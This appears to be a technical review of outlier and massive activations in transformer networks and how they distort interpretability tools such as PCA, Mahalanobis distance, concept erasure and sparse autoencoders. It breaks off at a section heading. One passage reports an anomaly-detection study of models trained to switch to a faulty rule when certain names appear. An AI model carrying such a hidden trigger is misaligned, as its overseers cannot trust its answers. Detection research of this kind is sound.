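# Heavy tails and outlier dimensions in neural network activations: their effect on interpretability methods and the robust alternatives

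## Where do interpretability methods assume that activations are Gaussian?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network represents and computes internally, mainly by studying its activations. An *activation* is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token, which is a word or a piece of a word (or, in image models, a patch of the image). Researchers collect activations for thousands or millions of tokens and look for structure in them, such as a direction that separates true statements from false ones.

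Many interpretability tools come from classical statistics. They summarise activations by their average and spread, or judge a reconstruction by its squared error. Both approaches suit Gaussian data, but the activations of trained networks are often not Gaussian. A few coordinates and a few tokens have values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, and the largest single values are called *massive activations*. The remaining values often have *heavy tails*, meaning that extremes are more common than under a Gaussian of the same variance. How much this harms each method depends on its assumptions.

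Most of the work concerns the *residual stream* of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of a token's original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. This vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer reads from it and adds to it through arbitrary linear maps, so one could rotate the space and the weights together without changing the model's behaviour. In theory, then, no single coordinate should be special, which is one reason researchers search for directions instead.

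### Mean, covariance and what they leave out

Suppose a layer had only two coordinates, and four tokens gave the activations (8, 5), (2, −1), (6, 1) and (4, 3). Their *mean* $\mu$ is (5, 2). Subtracting it leaves the deviations (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The *covariance matrix* averages the products of these deviations:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 4\\ 4 & 5\end{pmatrix}$$

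The 5s are the variances of the two coordinates, and the 4 records that the coordinates tend to rise and fall together.

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most. These are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, $\Sigma v_i = \lambda_i v_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along $v_i$. In the example, the first principal component (PC1) runs along (1, 1) with variance 9 and the second runs along (1, −1) with variance 1, so PC1 accounts for 90% of the total variance. *Whitening* multiplies each token's deviation from the mean by $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$. Here it divides the distance along (1, 1) by 3 and leaves the distance along (1, −1) unchanged. Afterwards, every direction has variance one, no two perpendicular directions are correlated, and all four tokens are equally far from the mean.

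For a Gaussian, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the whole description, since the density has no other parameters:

$$\log \mathcal{N}(x\mid\mu,\Sigma) = -\tfrac12 (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) - \tfrac12\log\det(2\pi\Sigma)$$

For any other distribution they fix the location and the overall spread and leave the shape open. The variance of 9 along the diagonal would come out the same if 99 tokens in 100 sat exactly at the mean and the hundredth lay 30 units away, equally often on either side. *Kurtosis*, the standardised fourth moment $\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^4]/\sigma^4$, tells such cases apart. It is 3 for every Gaussian, 2 for the four tokens along their diagonal, and 100 for the version with the rare distant token. (*Excess kurtosis* subtracts the 3.)

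Kurtosis can be computed across the coordinates of one token or across many tokens for one coordinate, and the two measure different things. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) computes it across the coordinates of each token, then averages over tokens. A high average means that a few coordinates are much larger in magnitude than the rest. Kurtosis across tokens shows whether a given coordinate has rare extreme values. A coordinate with the same huge value at every token would raise the first measure but would not be detected by the second, because it doesn't vary.

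Gaussian assumptions enter interpretability methods in three ways. Some methods explicitly fit a Gaussian density to the activations. Others use only the mean and covariance, and so implicitly treat them as a complete description of the activations, which they are only for Gaussians. A third group uses a squared-error loss, which weights each direction by its variance and is the natural measure of fit when errors are Gaussian. We can compute a mean or a PCA on any data with finite variance, Gaussian or not, but what we can conclude from the result depends on the method.

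### Methods that fit a Gaussian density

The plainest case is the Gaussian mixture, which describes the activation space as a set of overlapping regions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted such mixtures to the residual streams of the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with up to 32,000 regions each. The density is

$$p(x) = \sum_{k} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x\mid\mu_k, C_k)$$

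where $\pi_k$ is the weight of region $k$, $\mu_k$ its centre and $C_k$ its covariance. (They keep the covariances affordable with a low-rank form, the mixture of factor analysers.) Training minimises the average of $-\log p(x)$. Each activation then has a *responsibility* for every region, the probability that it came from there:

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x\mid\mu_k,C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(x\mid\mu_j,C_j)}$$

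A Gaussian's log density falls with the square of the distance from its mean. Along any one direction, a typical point therefore lowers the log-likelihood by about half a unit, while a point ten standard deviations out lowers it by 50, as much as a hundred typical points. Stretching a region towards the outlier, or giving it a region of its own, can reduce this penalty.

Some anomaly detection methods also fit Gaussians to activations explicitly. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and by a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another, then tried to detect the faulty mode from activations. One of their scores compares the likelihood of a test activation under two Gaussians, one fit to trusted examples and one to the unlabelled test set. Another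 starts from the same two Gaussians and lets both adapt as a mixture. On Mistral 7B, the first reached an average AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous example scores higher than a normal one) of 0.83, and the second 0.78. A third score, which whitens the test activations with the trusted covariance and looks for directions of excess variance, reached 0.94. The three scores differ in too many ways for this result to count against the Gaussian likelihood itself, but it shows that modelling the full density does not automatically work better than using the covariance alone.

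### Methods that use only the mean and the covariance

The *Mahalanobis distance* is the part of the Gaussian log density that depends on $x$, without the density around it:

$$d^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance $d^2$ is the ordinary squared distance after whitening. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) scored inputs to a classifier by their distance to the nearest class mean, with one covariance for all classes. Johnston and colleagues applied the single-mean version to the residual streams of language models. In 1,024 dimensions, $d^2$ averages 1,024 over the data used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, whatever their distribution, but its spread around that average depends on the distribution. For a Gaussian, the standard deviation is about 45, and the probability of exceeding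 any given distance is known. With heavy tails, the spread can be far larger, and the Gaussian probabilities no longer hold.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested whether image classifiers' features are Gaussian within each class. If they were, the lengths of the feature vectors would hardly vary. In one strong model, SwinV2-B, the lengths had heavy tails and the detector's score largely followed length, so images with short feature vectors were scored as familiar whether or not they were. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector also accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar ones. The figure was 31.3% for a vision transformer whose feature lengths varied roughly as expected under a Gaussian.

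Concept directions need even less. The commonest recipe is the difference of two means,

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

where $\mu^{+}$ is the mean activation over examples with the concept and $\mu^{-}$ the mean over examples without it. If researchers add such a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, it is a *steering vector*. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) describes a typical procedure: record the residual stream at the last token before the model's reply, average over two balanced sets of instructions, subtract, and rescale the result so that a separate strength setting controls the size of the push.

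Taking the difference of means requires no covariance estimate and no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it can work well. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared it with logistic regression, which fits a direction by minimising classification loss. They derived both directions from true and false statements about cities, then added each to LLaMA-2-13B's activations while the model judged false Spanish–English translations. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model became as confident as it is about true statements, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55. These results support using the difference of means to change a model's behaviour, but they don't show how far a few extreme activations might move either mean.

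For classification, Marks and Tegmark adjust the same vector by the covariance:

$$p(x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta^\top\Sigma^{-1}x\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\Sigma$ is the covariance around each class's own mean. This method is linear discriminant analysis, and it is equivalent to whitening the data and then projecting onto the whitened $\theta$. With the two-coordinate covariance from above and a mean difference of (2, 1), the adjusted direction is proportional to (2, −1). The coordinates share a lot of variation unrelated to the class, so subtracting the second from the first improves the probe. An error in $\Sigma$ can therefore flip the sign of a coordinate's weight. On any data, the adjusted direction maximizes the separation of class means relative to the variance within classes. Marks and Tegmark prove that if the classes are Gaussian and share a covariance,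 it is also the direction that logistic regression finds with unlimited data.

*Concept erasure* runs the other way and removes a concept from the activations. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean, or equivalently when the cross-covariance $\Sigma_{XZ}$ between activations $X$ and labels $Z$ is zero. Their least-squares eraser achieves this with the smallest possible mean squared change:

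$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x-\mu)$$

LEACE subtracts the mean from $x$, whitens the result with $W$, projects it onto the column space of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$ with $P$, undoes the whitening with the pseudoinverse $W^{+}$, and subtracts what remains from the original $x$. For a binary concept, it removes at most one direction in whitened coordinates (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026).

The proof requires finite second moments but not Gaussian activations, so the eraser relies on weaker assumptions than the probe. But its guarantee covers only linear predictors under convex losses, and groups with equal means can still differ considerably. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score may still rank the two groups correctly. For example, suppose one group always scores 0, while the other scores −1 90% of the time and +9 the remaining 10%. Both means are 0, yet a member of the first group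 outscores a member of the second 90% of the time. If both groups were Gaussian with the same covariance, equal means would make their distributions identical, and no score could distinguish them.

### Methods that minimise squared error

PCA is a squared-error method as well as a covariance method, because its first $k$ components give the best $k$-dimensional linear reconstruction of the data in squared error, whatever the distribution. The coordinates along different components are always uncorrelated, but they are guaranteed to be independent only if the data is Gaussian. Otherwise, one coordinate can still carry information about another.

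PCA ranks directions by variance, so the ranking depends on which data go in. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied PCA to several hundred vectors, each representing a role a language model can play, and found that between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance among roles. The components of this "persona space" explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations on ordinary chat replies. Marks and Tegmark found that the top two components reflected whether statements were true, in datasets they had built to vary in little else. They limited their number comparisons to numbers above fifty because the top components mostly tracked the size of the numbers when smaller ones were included.

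A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, set out its steps, which in slightly simplified notation are:

$$z_{\text{pre}} = W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \phi(z_{\text{pre}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

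The encoder subtracts a learned bias $b$, which can serve as the mean, and computes one score for each dictionary entry. The dictionary has more entries than $x$ has coordinates. The function $\phi$ then sets most scores to zero. ReLU zeroes the negative scores, and training adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$ to keep the others small. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and needs no penalty. The decoder sums the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, weighted by $z$, and adds $b$ back.

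A *feature* is one dictionary entry, made up of a direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and the strength $z_j$ at which it fires. A *dead feature* never fires on any input. Only finitely many inputs can be checked, so Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, count a feature as dead if it has not fired in ten million tokens.

Both variants train on the squared error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$. Up to constants, this is the negative log-likelihood of $x$ if the errors are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. An SAE thus makes no assumption that activations are Gaussian, and its sparse codes would be an odd choice if they were. The covariance comes in through the priorities that the loss sets. The usual score, the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU), makes this visible. If $e_i$ is the share of the variance along principal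 component $i$ that the SAE fails to rebuild, then

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i e_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

In the two-coordinate example, with variances 9 and 1, an SAE that misses 5% of the variance along PC1 and 80% along the other direction has an FVU of 12.5%. During training, explaining one more percentage point of the variance along PC1 reduces the reconstruction error as much as explaining nine more points along the other direction.

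Real activations can be far more lopsided. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the language models that they studied. They therefore also report a *content FVU*, the same ratio with PC1 left out of both the error and the total:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert P_\perp(x-\hat{x})\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert P_\perp(x-\mu)\rVert^2}, \qquad P_\perp = I - v_1v_1^\top$$

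For the SAE in the example, the content FVU is 80%.

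## What kinds of outliers occur in activations, and why do models produce them?

When a single direction holds 99% of a layer's variance, the cause may be one token or an entire coordinate. To tell these cases apart, we can arrange the activations for one text as a table, with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate. The numbers here are only illustrative:

| Token | A | B | C | D |
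|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2,500 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| river | 0.3 | −8.4 | 5.1 | −0.4 |
| froze | −0.2 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| overnight | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.0 | −0.3 |

Column A contains a massive activation, a single huge value in an otherwise ordinary column. Column B is large on most tokens, with varying size and sign. Column C has almost the same large value on every token, and column D is ordinary. B and C are both *outlier dimensions*, coordinates that are unusually large on many or all tokens. Nearly all of A's variance comes from its one huge value. C has hardly any variance and mainly shifts the mean.

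### Definitions and typical sizes

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) defines a massive activation as one whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The largest values reached 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B and more than 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B. For a short sentence, at most four of the about 40,000 activations in a LLaMA2-7B layer are massive. They occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations occur only at the first token, whatever that token is. Mixtral also has them at some words that carry little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

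These thresholds suit large models, but smaller models show the same pattern at lower values. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) therefore drop the thresholds in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* and study the largest coordinate at the token where the extreme values occur.

The term *outlier feature* comes from research on quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. A simple 8-bit scheme divides the range from zero to the largest value into 127 equal steps. If the largest value is 60, each step is about 0.47 wide, and a typical value of 0.2 rounds to zero. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) looks for the coordinates that cause this damage, and calls a coordinate an outlier feature if its magnitude is at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and on at least 6% of tokens. ("Feature" here means a coordinate, not an SAE dictionary entry.) In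 models with 6.7 billion parameters, these outliers affected every layer and 75% of tokens. One sequence contained about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six coordinates.

*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) defined a third pattern, the nearly constant offset. A column qualifies if its mean exceeds the overall mean by more than four standard deviations and its own standard deviation is below 1/3. In LLaMA and GPT-2 models, such columns first appeared after the normalisation step that precedes attention, which rescales each token's vector and then multiplies every coordinate by a learned gain. The gains alone produced the new offsets, so a block's input can contain offsets that the residual stream lacks. Offsets can also occur in the residual stream itself. In the image model MAE ViT-L, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that coordinate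 927 had uniformly large values at every token. Later sections discuss the size of an offset relative to its spread, which matters for SAEs, and last-layer dimensions that favour frequent words.

Massive activations do not always occur in outlier features. Sun and colleagues (2024) applied the quantisation definition to 100 sequences and found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which was a coordinate with massive activations. The two may overlap in other models. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that specific coordinates in GPT2-Medium had outliers at all token positions, with the most extreme values at the first. In such a model, removing the first token would eliminate the largest values but leave the outlier dimensions in place.

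### How a massive activation forms and disappears

A transformer layer consists of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations through these blocks in Llama and Qwen models. The values rise abruptly in one or two early feed-forward blocks, stay nearly constant through the middle of the network, and vanish near the end. The rise happens in the second of 32 layers in LLaMA2-7B and in the seventh of 36 in Qwen3-8B.

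The process starts in the attention block, where tokens can attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, so the block applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map turns it towards a particular direction $s$. The token's identity hardly matters, since in each of seven models over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks reach the same direction in a similar way, because they attend mostly to themselves in early attention heads.

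Next, a feed-forward block amplifies the token. In Llama models, this block computes

$$\text{FFN}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big)$$

where $h$ is the normalised input and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The function $\text{SiLU}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones almost to zero. The block thus multiplies two functions of the same input, and doubling a large input can quadruple the output. For LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues (2026) approximated the output in an affected coordinate $k$ as

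$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top h)^2$$

with $\lambda_k$ far larger than for ordinary coordinates. The direction $s$ is almost the same for all affected coordinates, which explains why they grow together and keep fixed ratios to one another.

This derivation assumes that SiLU barely changes its input. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that only one of the six models they examined came close to meeting this assumption. They identified a simpler trigger, a single coordinate of the block's input, which is coordinate 894 in Llama-3.2-1B. In one example, its value was 8.8 at the first token, while every other coordinate stayed below 2 in magnitude. They tested this by feeding the block random heavy-tailed vectors. Moving a vector's largest value to coordinate 894 produced massive activations in the output, but moving it to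 coordinate 0 or 1742 did not.

The growth is still quadratic in their analysis. When the trigger coordinate has a large value $x$, the output approaches $x^2y^*$, where $y^*$ is a fixed combination of the columns of $W_{\text{down}}$. One column accounts for 99.98% of the squared coefficients and is concentrated on the coordinates that become massive. The two accounts therefore describe the same amplifier but differ on how narrow its trigger is.

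The residual stream then carries the values forward almost unchanged, because the middle blocks' contributions to these coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. Near the end, one or more blocks add large values of the opposite sign. In LLaMA2-13B, Raman and colleagues measured an early value of −1,211 in coordinate 4743, followed by +415 and +824 in the last two layers. Activations collected from a middle layer will therefore include massive activations that may be absent from the final output.

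### How a huge value creates an attention sink

Attention compares each token's *query* vector with the *key* vectors of the tokens that token can attend to. A softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the block uses them to compute a weighted sum of those tokens' *value* vectors. An *attention sink* is a token that receives a large share of the weight regardless of its content. Kaul and colleagues measured that the first token in GPT2-Medium received 52% of all attention.

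Massive activations do not enter this comparison at full size. Llama models first normalise each token's vector:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Normalisation limits each coordinate's magnitude to $\sqrt d$, before the learned gains are applied. In LLaMA2-7B, which has $d = 4{,}096$ coordinates, the two largest massive activations average 2,557 and −1,507. Normalisation turns them into about 55 and −32, while a typical value of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004. Almost nothing specific to the token remains, so the normalised vector and the key computed from it are nearly the same in every text.

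A sink appears in heads where other tokens' queries lie closer to this fixed key than to ordinary keys. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* that sink tokens have unusually small value vectors, so attending to them contributes little. Sun and colleagues (2024) report that this contribution is nearly identical for all tokens, so it acts as a constant bias. A head with nothing useful to add can therefore place its weight on the sink and leave the other tokens' representations mostly unchanged.

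The order of events fits this explanation. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compared the layer where the first token's largest value jumps with the layer where attention to that token jumps. The value jumped two layers before attention in GPT-2, one layer before in Pythia, and at the same layer in Llama. But the connection is weaker in some designs. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sink tokens rank lower and less consistently by magnitude in some recent models that replace most of their attention layers with linear attention.

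### What happens when researchers delete the values

Sun and colleagues (2024) set the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. They measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts text less accurately. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| Intervention | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
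|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their own averages | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Accuracy is the average over five question-answering and reasoning tests. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect. Both models thus depend heavily on the massive activations being present, but hardly at all on how they vary from text to text. That variation is small anyway, with a standard deviation of 141 around the average of 2,557. An analyst can exclude the first token when estimating a covariance, since this doesn't affect the model's computation the way deleting the values inside the model does.

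Models' predictions depend heavily on outlier dimensions. When Dettmers and colleagues set their outlier features to zero, perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates raised it by about 0.1%. Raman and colleagues changed the gains that produce constant offsets. In Llama-3.2-3B, they replaced the gains that were more than four standard deviations out with their mean, which raised perplexity from 7.8 to 11.4. Doing the same to random gains raised it only to 7.9.

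They also report a result on massive activations that seems to contradict the collapse in LLaMA2. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the extreme values inside the feed-forward block, just before the multiplication by $W_{\text{down}}$, raised perplexity only from 6.9 to 7.1. Zeroing them just after it raised perplexity to 21,601. Measurements on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B suggest an explanation. Zeroing before the multiplication shrank the two resulting outputs from 328 and −303 to 24 and −22, but barely changed their ratio. Since normalisation discards overall size, later blocks may still have received nearly the same vector. If so, the experiment shows that the model tolerates a smaller massive activation, but not whether it tolerates removing it completely.

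Vision transformers depend on similar constants. Sun and colleagues (2024) found massive activations in the large CLIP and DINOv2 models, in fixed coordinates but at varying image patches. In CLIP, setting the two largest to zero significantly lowered classification accuracy, whereas setting them to their averages barely changed it.

Darcet and colleagues had earlier added *register tokens* to such models, extra learned tokens that do not correspond to any patch. They suggested that registers collect information about the whole image. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, massive activations occurred at only one of the four registers and at no patch. However, when Sun and colleagues (2024) replaced all register activations at every layer with their averages over 10,000 images, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0% in that model and changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in three smaller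 ones. For classification, then, the registers mostly supply constants. Tasks that need more detail than a class label could depend on them differently.

### Are massive activations an artefact or a function?

A trained model can depend on massive activations even if training didn't have to produce them, so researchers have to train models differently to find out whether these activations are necessary.

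The softmax is a likely cause, because it forces every head to distribute its full weight even when no token is relevant. Sun and colleagues (2024) gave each head in a small GPT-2 model an additional learned key and value, which serve as a built-in sink. The model performed as well as the standard one and had no massive activations. An and colleagues then trained five GPT-2 variants to find out which part of this change mattered. Adding a learned constant to the attention output did not prevent the outliers, even when the constant's strength depended on the context. The outliers disappeared when the model had the additional key and value, or when it instead had a learned factor that scaled the attention output according to the context. This suggests that massive activations help a head reduce its output.

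Kaul and colleagues tried a simpler change, which they call softmax-1:

$$\text{softmax-1}(x_i) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The extra 1 in the denominator lets all the weights be close to zero at once. The first token's share of attention fell from 46% to 4%, but large outliers remained. The apparent conflict with the two earlier experiments may come from a difference in measurement: An and colleagues tracked the largest values in each layer, whereas Kaul and colleagues also counted coordinates that are large at all positions. Providing an alternative to the sink may remove the massive activations at the first token but leave the outlier dimensions.

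The largest set of training experiments favours the view that massive activations are an artefact. Sun and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time. In this selection of their results, the sink ratio measures how widespread attention sinks are.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
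| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Learned gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

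Normalising each block's output prevents any single block from adding a huge value, yet the sinks remain and the model predicts text at least as well. Training only on distant positions produces far fewer sinks but activations ten times as large. Sinks and massive activations therefore do not require each other, even though one produces the other in standard models. The type of feed-forward block matters less. Massive activations also appeared in a model made only of attention blocks, where they built up gradually to 637.

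Gates do not always remove both attention sinks and massive activations. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that a gate in Pythia-410M reduced both, with the largest activation falling from 643 to 157. In a smaller pilot, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that a gate reduced the largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2, but attention to the sink fell by only 17%, which was within the variation between random seeds.

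Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, reached the opposite conclusion with models of 160 and 290 million parameters. Vemula tested whether massive activations arise because the residual stream has to serve as both a scratchpad and the place where the answer is kept. The experiment split the residual stream into a scratch stream, which layers can overwrite, and a protected stream, which they can only add to. By the end of training, the model's predictions came from the protected stream alone. If the double role were the cause, that stream should have stayed free of outliers.

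It did not. In the 290-million-parameter model, the protected stream had a persistent outlier that was 3.4 times as large at the first token as its average over all tokens. A stronger penalty on writing to the stream raised this ratio to 4.7. The largest coordinate's average magnitude was 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in a standard model. All perplexities at this scale were between 55.4 and 57.7.

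This is weak evidence that massive activations are functional. The outlier occupied coordinate 22 in both streams, and the protected stream receives its content from the scratch stream, so copying could account for much of the result. The standard 290-million-parameter model was also an odd baseline. Its main outlier was about as large at the first token as elsewhere (a ratio of 1.01), so it resembled an outlier dimension more than a massive activation. Vemula trained only one model per configuration. The experiment is evidence against the idea that separating the two roles is enough to remove outliers, but it does not outweigh the evidence from the 7-billion-parameter models that worked without large outliers.

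Another proposed function is robustness to small, deliberately harmful changes in the input. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found massive activations in simple residual networks and the image classifier ResNet18 as well as in transformers. They proved that, under certain conditions on the weights, a sufficiently large coordinate keeps an input far from the points where a network's neurons switch on or off, so small changes have simpler effects. During training, robustness and massive activations rose together. When they zeroed the top four values in a small GPT, the share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 59.4% to 2.0%. Zeroing four random values lowered it only to 57.3%.

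But this also lowered ordinary accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, so the attack acted on an already damaged model. Setting the values to their averages would be a more informative comparison because it avoids that damage in LLaMA2. The proof shows what a large value can do, but not that training produces it for this purpose.

### What determines their size and position

The training recipe has a large influence on activation size, which helps explain why standard models reach values in the thousands when a model can work with a maximum of 92. McClendon and colleagues studied *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. They resumed training a 51-million-parameter model from a point near the peak of its activations. The median magnitude kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also declined.

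They explain the peak as a balance. Let $w$ be the weights that write to a massive coordinate, $m$ the size of the activation, and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. The optimiser's updates make $w$ grow at a relative rate $\tilde G$, while weight decay shrinks it at rate $\lambda$, so growth stops when $\tilde G=\lambda$. If $m$ is proportional to $\lVert w\rVert$ and the total push $\lVert w\rVert\tilde G$ weakens as $1/m$, then

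$$\tilde G \propto \frac{1}{m^2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m_{\text{peak}} \propto \lambda^{-1/2}$$

Quadrupling weight decay should therefore halve the peak, which corresponds to an exponent of −0.5. The measured exponents were between −0.51 and −0.57, but the $1/m$ rule was inferred from these same measurements, so the match is not an independent test. The balance also explains only the rise and the peak, not the later decline, when the activation shrank while the weights behind it were still growing.

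A large value may still be useful during training. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so their error gradients accumulate there. Normalisation divides a token's gradient by the token's overall size, so a larger sink reduces this accumulation. McClendon and colleagues confirmed that the gradient falls in proportion to the token's overall size. Removing the largest coordinate changed that size by only about 5%, because other large coordinates also contributed. The coordinates that produce the sink are similarly redundant. In Pythia-410M, partway through training, removing one of the top three lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08.

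Which coordinates take extreme values appears to be arbitrary. Three copies of Pythia-410M trained with different random seeds shared none of their top three coordinates, so a coordinate number such as 1415 has no meaning outside one trained model. It is still puzzling that the extreme values fall on single coordinates, since the architecture gives little reason to favor them over other directions.

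The likely cause is the optimiser. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights directly along the gradient, and works the same way in any rotated coordinate system. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's past gradients, so its updates depend on the coordinate system. Elhage and colleagues attributed coordinate-aligned outliers to Adam after ruling out normalisation and limited numerical precision. Kaul and colleagues then tested this idea by training GPT-2 models with different optimisers. The kurtosis across each token's coordinates was 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, which rescales updates in a similar way. With SGD it was about 3, the Gaussian value, but the SGD model learned most slowly and ended with the worst perplexity.

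To keep Adam's speed, they designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients by an orthogonal matrix and tracks their typical sizes in the rotated coordinates. Combined with softmax-1, it reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without harming performance. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way had a perplexity of 13.3, which rose to 13.6 after crude 4-bit quantisation. The same quantisation raised the original GPT2-XL's perplexity from 23.2 to 7,982. In models with 130 million parameters, *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) likewise found fewer outliers with SGD and with optimisers that apply Adam-style scaling in rotated coordinates. Smaller learning rates and a larger value of the constant that Adam adds to its denominator also reduced outliers.

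The approach also works in longer training runs. McClendon and colleagues describe a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens, replacing Adam with an optimiser chosen to avoid special coordinates. The model did not have the usual activation outliers.

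## Leaving the outliers aside, are activations Gaussian?

Activations need not be Gaussian even after an analyst drops the first token and the largest coordinates. Histograms of the remaining values usually have a single peak and resemble a Gaussian near the centre, but with heavier tails. A histogram of single values also does not determine the joint distribution of the coordinates in an activation vector, which methods such as Gaussian mixtures model.

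Published measurements often seem to conflict because some use the coordinates of a single token, some use the projections of many tokens onto one direction, and some pool every value in a layer. The same activations can look Gaussian in one of these samples and heavy-tailed in another.

### The rotation test

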